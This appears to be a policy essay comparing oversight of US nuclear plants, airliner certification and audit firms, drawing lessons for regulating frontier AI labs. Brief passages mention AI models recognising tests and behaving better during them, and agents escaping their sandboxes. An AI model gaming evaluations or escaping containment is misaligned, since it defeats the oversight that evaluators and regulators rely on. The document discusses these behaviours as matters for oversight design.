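Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and auditors also run short of experts and come under pressure from politicians and the firms they oversee. In the United States, private and public bodies have shared oversight of all three industries for decades. Each industry has had at least one serious failure, which provides evidence of what the overseers missed.

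### Nuclear power: inspectors from other plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, on top of strict federal rules. By December the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, kept its power to license reactors, fine their owners and shut them down. INPO has no legal authority over its members, but every American company that operates a nuclear plant belongs to it.

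The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, describes how it puts pressure on a badly run plant:

1. About 20 inspectors visit each plant every two years. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection.
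2. They spend two weeks on site and watch operators handle simulated emergencies.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grade secret from the public.
4. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room, 26 of them in 2010, and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.
5. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looks at the grades and charges better plants less.

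Michael Morris, who chaired a large power company, told Claims Journal (2010) that the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. INPO pays industry salaries, which helps it avoid the government's shortage of experts. Its members funded its $99 million budget in 2010, which was about ten times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI's model testers in 2024.

Insurance makes INPO membership less voluntary than it looks. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site, and NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* notes that only one company sells it. That company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, expects its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight. An operator that left INPO could therefore lose insurance it legally needs. As of 2011, no operator had left.

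INPO keeps its reports secret because it believes plant staff would otherwise be less candid. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the drawbacks of this secrecy for the public. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep them, copy them or base regulatory action on them. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

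### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Much of INPO's reputation comes from Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where control-room staff slept on duty. The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant in 1987, and that an INPO grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. Records from the time point to a different sequence of events. They include a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, which an executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988), and the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

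- **December 1984:** INPO finds that performance is declining and tells the owner's top executives.
- **December 1985:** INPO gives the plant a 5, its worst grade. The plant keeps running.
- **October 1986:** INPO inspects again and raises the grade to 4.
- **24 March 1987:** The NRC receives a report that operators have been sleeping.
- **31 March 1987:** The NRC orders the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours.

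The plant thus ran for 15 months after INPO gave it the worst possible grade. The tip came from General Electric engineers whom the owner had contracted to make the operators more professional. They told the owner's managers first, without success, and then told the NRC. Staff had been sleeping or inattentive for at least five months, so the problem existed within weeks of the inspection that raised the plant's grade. The NRC had criticised the plant's management in 1986, but its inspectors had not caught the sleeping either.

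INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In its recovery plan, the owner mostly blamed the operators. INPO warned that the plan might satisfy the NRC but its improvements would not last, because the executives who had tolerated the problems were still in charge. The owner refused INPO's request to read its internal investigation, then let one INPO manager see it at headquarters. Witnesses had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room.

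In January 1988 Pate wrote to the owner's board and called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wanted the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC to see the letter too. The company's president resigned in February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March the company announced that its chief executive would retire and that his successor would come from another utility, according to NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) put the fine at $1.25 million, then the largest in the NRC's history. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

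INPO identified the problems at Peach Bottom years before the shutdown, but its advice had little effect until the NRC stopped the owner from selling electricity.

### Safer plants, with several possible causes

American reactors became much safer by most of the measures that the NRC tracks. Reyes (2005), in *FY 2004 Results of the Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors*, gives these averages per plant:

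| | 1988 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency shutdowns | 2.41 | 0.56 |
| Significant events | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Safety system failures | 3.25 | 0.74 |
| Workers' combined radiation exposure (person-rem) | 364 | 102 |

By 2008 emergency shutdowns had fallen further, to 0.29 per reactor, according to NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC also changed a great deal over the same decades. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) credits measures such as placing at least two government inspectors at every site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. It does not mention INPO.

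Financial incentives are another possible cause. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned the market price for their power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at the sold reactors relative to those that had not changed hands. The estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, as Hausman acknowledges in a summary for LSE (2014). But owners had a financial reason to avoid even a simple emergency shutdown, which costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted by Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

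The measures that improved most may also not be the most important. The NRC separately counts "precursors", events that raise the chance of damage to a reactor's core by at least one in a million. Reyes reports no statistically significant trend in these between 1993 and 2003. The worst came to light in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO called it the most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island and noted that the NRC had let the plant delay the inspection that found it. INPO had also been inspecting the plant, and the public learned of its critical report when it was leaked, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

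INPO now also monitors plants' data between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO tells a plant in writing where it must improve. Government oversight looks less secure. Camacho reports that NRC chair Ho Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to inspect plants less often. The NRC also did not finish some of its 2025 inspections because of the government shutdown. If Peach Bottom is a guide, INPO will find it harder to persuade a stubborn owner when the NRC is less likely to act.

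### Aviation: the manufacturer's employees as the regulator's deputies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these people individually. Under a system it created in 2005, a large manufacturer could run an approval unit and choose the members itself. Boeing's unit grew to about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50 staff. The oil spill commission praised the FAA's use of manufacturers' engineers as an example of government and industry sharing experts.

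Seven years later, the first of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. Later investigations by Congress and the Transportation Department's inspector general established how the FAA lost track of it:

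1. Boeing first described MCAS as a system for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and it could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees.
2. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It could now move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees, do so repeatedly, and act on a single sensor.
3. Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training did not.
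4. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots turned out to need simulator training.
5. The FAA handed approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's own unit and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

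Delegation gave the FAA access to expertise it could not afford to hire. But the agency learned about a dangerous change only if Boeing chose to explain it, and Boeing stood to lose money by doing so. Members of the approval unit could have warned the FAA, but Boeing controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

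- The FAA approves each person who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. They face penalties if they hide it.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions about a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.
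- Managers who interfere with the unit's members can be fined, and members can talk directly to FAA advisers.

An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's structure still made retaliation against unit members possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. The FAA responded to the blowout by limiting Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. Officials can use a production cap more easily than a shutdown because it hurts a manufacturer without closing it.

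### Financial audit: from peer review to public inspection

Publicly traded American companies must pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself, and the biggest audit firms reviewed one another's work. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest, earned $52 million in 2000 from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Enron had hidden debts in off-the-books partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. About a month later, the rival firm Deloitte published a peer review that gave Andersen a passing grade.

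Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Its clients left and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed 28,000 people in the United States.

INPO also relies on peers, but its inspectors come from many companies and work under permanent staff. If the inspectors missed a problem, their own employers could suffer. An audit firm reviewing another had less to lose from being lenient, and if it was harsh, it could expect a harsh review in return.

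In July 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its five members and must approve its rules and budget, much as it supervises FINRA. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds the inspectors, so an audit firm can't punish a strict inspector by withholding money.

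#### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB inspects the biggest firms every year and others at least every three years. Its inspectors read the files of selected audits. In 2023 they found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the figure fell to 39 per cent overall, and from 26 to 20 per cent for the four biggest firms. These rates overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors concentrate on riskier audits. A poor audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong.

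Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, another of the biggest firms, tried to improve its inspection results by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and going back over those files. Some of the lists came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI evaluators face the same problem when a model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

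The best evidence on whether inspections help comes from Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, who studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. He compared auditors in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors with auditors in countries that kept them out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. A warning is not always correct, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but similar differences between the auditors were absent before inspections became possible. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett separately found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the PCAOB had begun inspecting the companies' auditors, which suggests that investors trusted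 the figures more.

#### The 2010 ruling and the board's position now

A small accounting firm and a campaign group argued that the PCAOB's structure violated the Constitution because the President had too little control over it. The SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for serious misconduct, and the President could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court agreed, five to four, that combining these two layers of protection was unconstitutional. It struck down the limit on removing PCAOB members and left the rest of the law in place.

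Since then the SEC has had the power to dismiss the members at will. It removed the chair in 2021 and, under a new administration, pressed the next one to resign in July 2025. The House of Representatives had voted that May to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The PCAOB entered 2026 with a smaller budget and a new chair. Its independence from the audit firms has not protected it from changes of government. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and Congress would likewise have to decide who can dismiss its leaders.

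### Five conditions, tested against frontier AI

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Financial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can overseers measure failure? | Yes, through frequent small faults | Yes, through crashes and recorded incidents | Partly, often years later |
| How many firms matter? | 26 operators in 2010 | Two makers of most large airliners, one of them American | Four dominant firms |
| How does the regulator learn of problems? | Inspectors on site, compulsory reports and tips | Before 2020, largely from the manufacturer | Inspectors read the audit files |
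| Is closure a credible threat? | Yes, for a single plant | Yes, for an aircraft model | For small firms, but hardly for the big four |
| Do firms pay for one another's failures? | Yes, by law | Only through lost public confidence | Only through stricter rules |

Nuclear operators all count emergency shutdowns the same way and must report them, so the NRC can see a plant getting worse before anyone is hurt. The nearest equivalent for AI labs is an agent escaping its sandbox, but labs have no common definition of an escape. A shared definition and a duty to report would be fairly easy to introduce. Nuclear precursors, the minor events that can lead to accidents, are a reason for caution, though, because a lab could reduce its minor escapes without becoming less likely to cause a catastrophe.

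There are only about five frontier labs, so a regulator could get to know each of them well, but peer inspection would be harder than in nuclear power. Nuclear operators could lend one another engineers because they used a few known designs and had few secrets to protect. The oil spill commission expected drilling companies to be warier of showing rivals their technology, and AI labs have even more reason to be wary.

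The audit industry shows that officials can become reluctant to punish a firm when few others remain. In 2005 prosecutors had a strong criminal case against KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters, but they accepted a $456 million settlement, partly because a conviction might have reduced the big four audit firms to three. In 2024 the SEC had no such worry about BF Borgers, a small firm that it accused of faking audits on a huge scale, and it barred the firm permanently. Officials might be reluctant to punish an AI lab whose models run in hospitals, banks and government departments, as they were with KPMG.

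**Information reaching the regulator.** The engineers at Peach Bottom could call an agency able to act within a week. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic may see as much as those engineers did, and they can publish a warning, but no American agency has clear authority to act on it as quickly. OpenAI is in some ways closer to Boeing before 2020, since regulators have depended on the company to say what its agents did. Legislators could copy two parts of the 2020 aviation reform without creating a new agency: a duty to disclose any major change in what a system can do, and protection for employees who speak directly to officials.

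The NRC closed one plant and the FAA grounded one type of aircraft, and neither had to destroy the company to do it. For AI, a threat to stop a single model or training run is likewise more credible than a threat to close a lab. The European Commission already has that power over models, and the US government used export controls to similar effect in June 2026, but neither can recall copies that people have downloaded.

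Nuclear operators accepted INPO because they believed that one more accident could put them all out of business. Critics of an INPO for AI point out that an accident at one lab does not threaten the others in the same way. Anthropic and Google kept selling their models after the Hugging Face attack. A lab can even gain customers from a rival's accident, which most nuclear operators in 1979 could not do because they were regional monopolies.

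The objection is serious but incomplete. The attack caused political trouble for labs that had no part in it, and INPO survived when half the reactors passed to companies that competed in electricity markets. But companies don't automatically come to believe that they share a common fate, and this is true even of newcomers to the nuclear industry. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit.

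The oil spill commission urged the oil industry to create its own version of INPO. In 2011 the industry instead set up a weaker body, a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, the trade association that had lobbied for years against stricter rules.

US law gives nuclear power companies a financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all the other reactors must help to pay, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the NRC. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for another company's accident, so it has a good reason to want other companies' reactors inspected.

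Cristian Trout, who works on insurance for AI, has proposed following nuclear law by making AI developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit and requiring them to insure against the cost. Insurers are not ready to offer this cover. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price the risk until governments set clear rules on who is liable. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly. A pool shared by AI developers would also have few contributors. To match the roughly $15 billion available from reactor owners, five labs would each have to promise $3 billion, which Google could afford far more easily than a new lab could.
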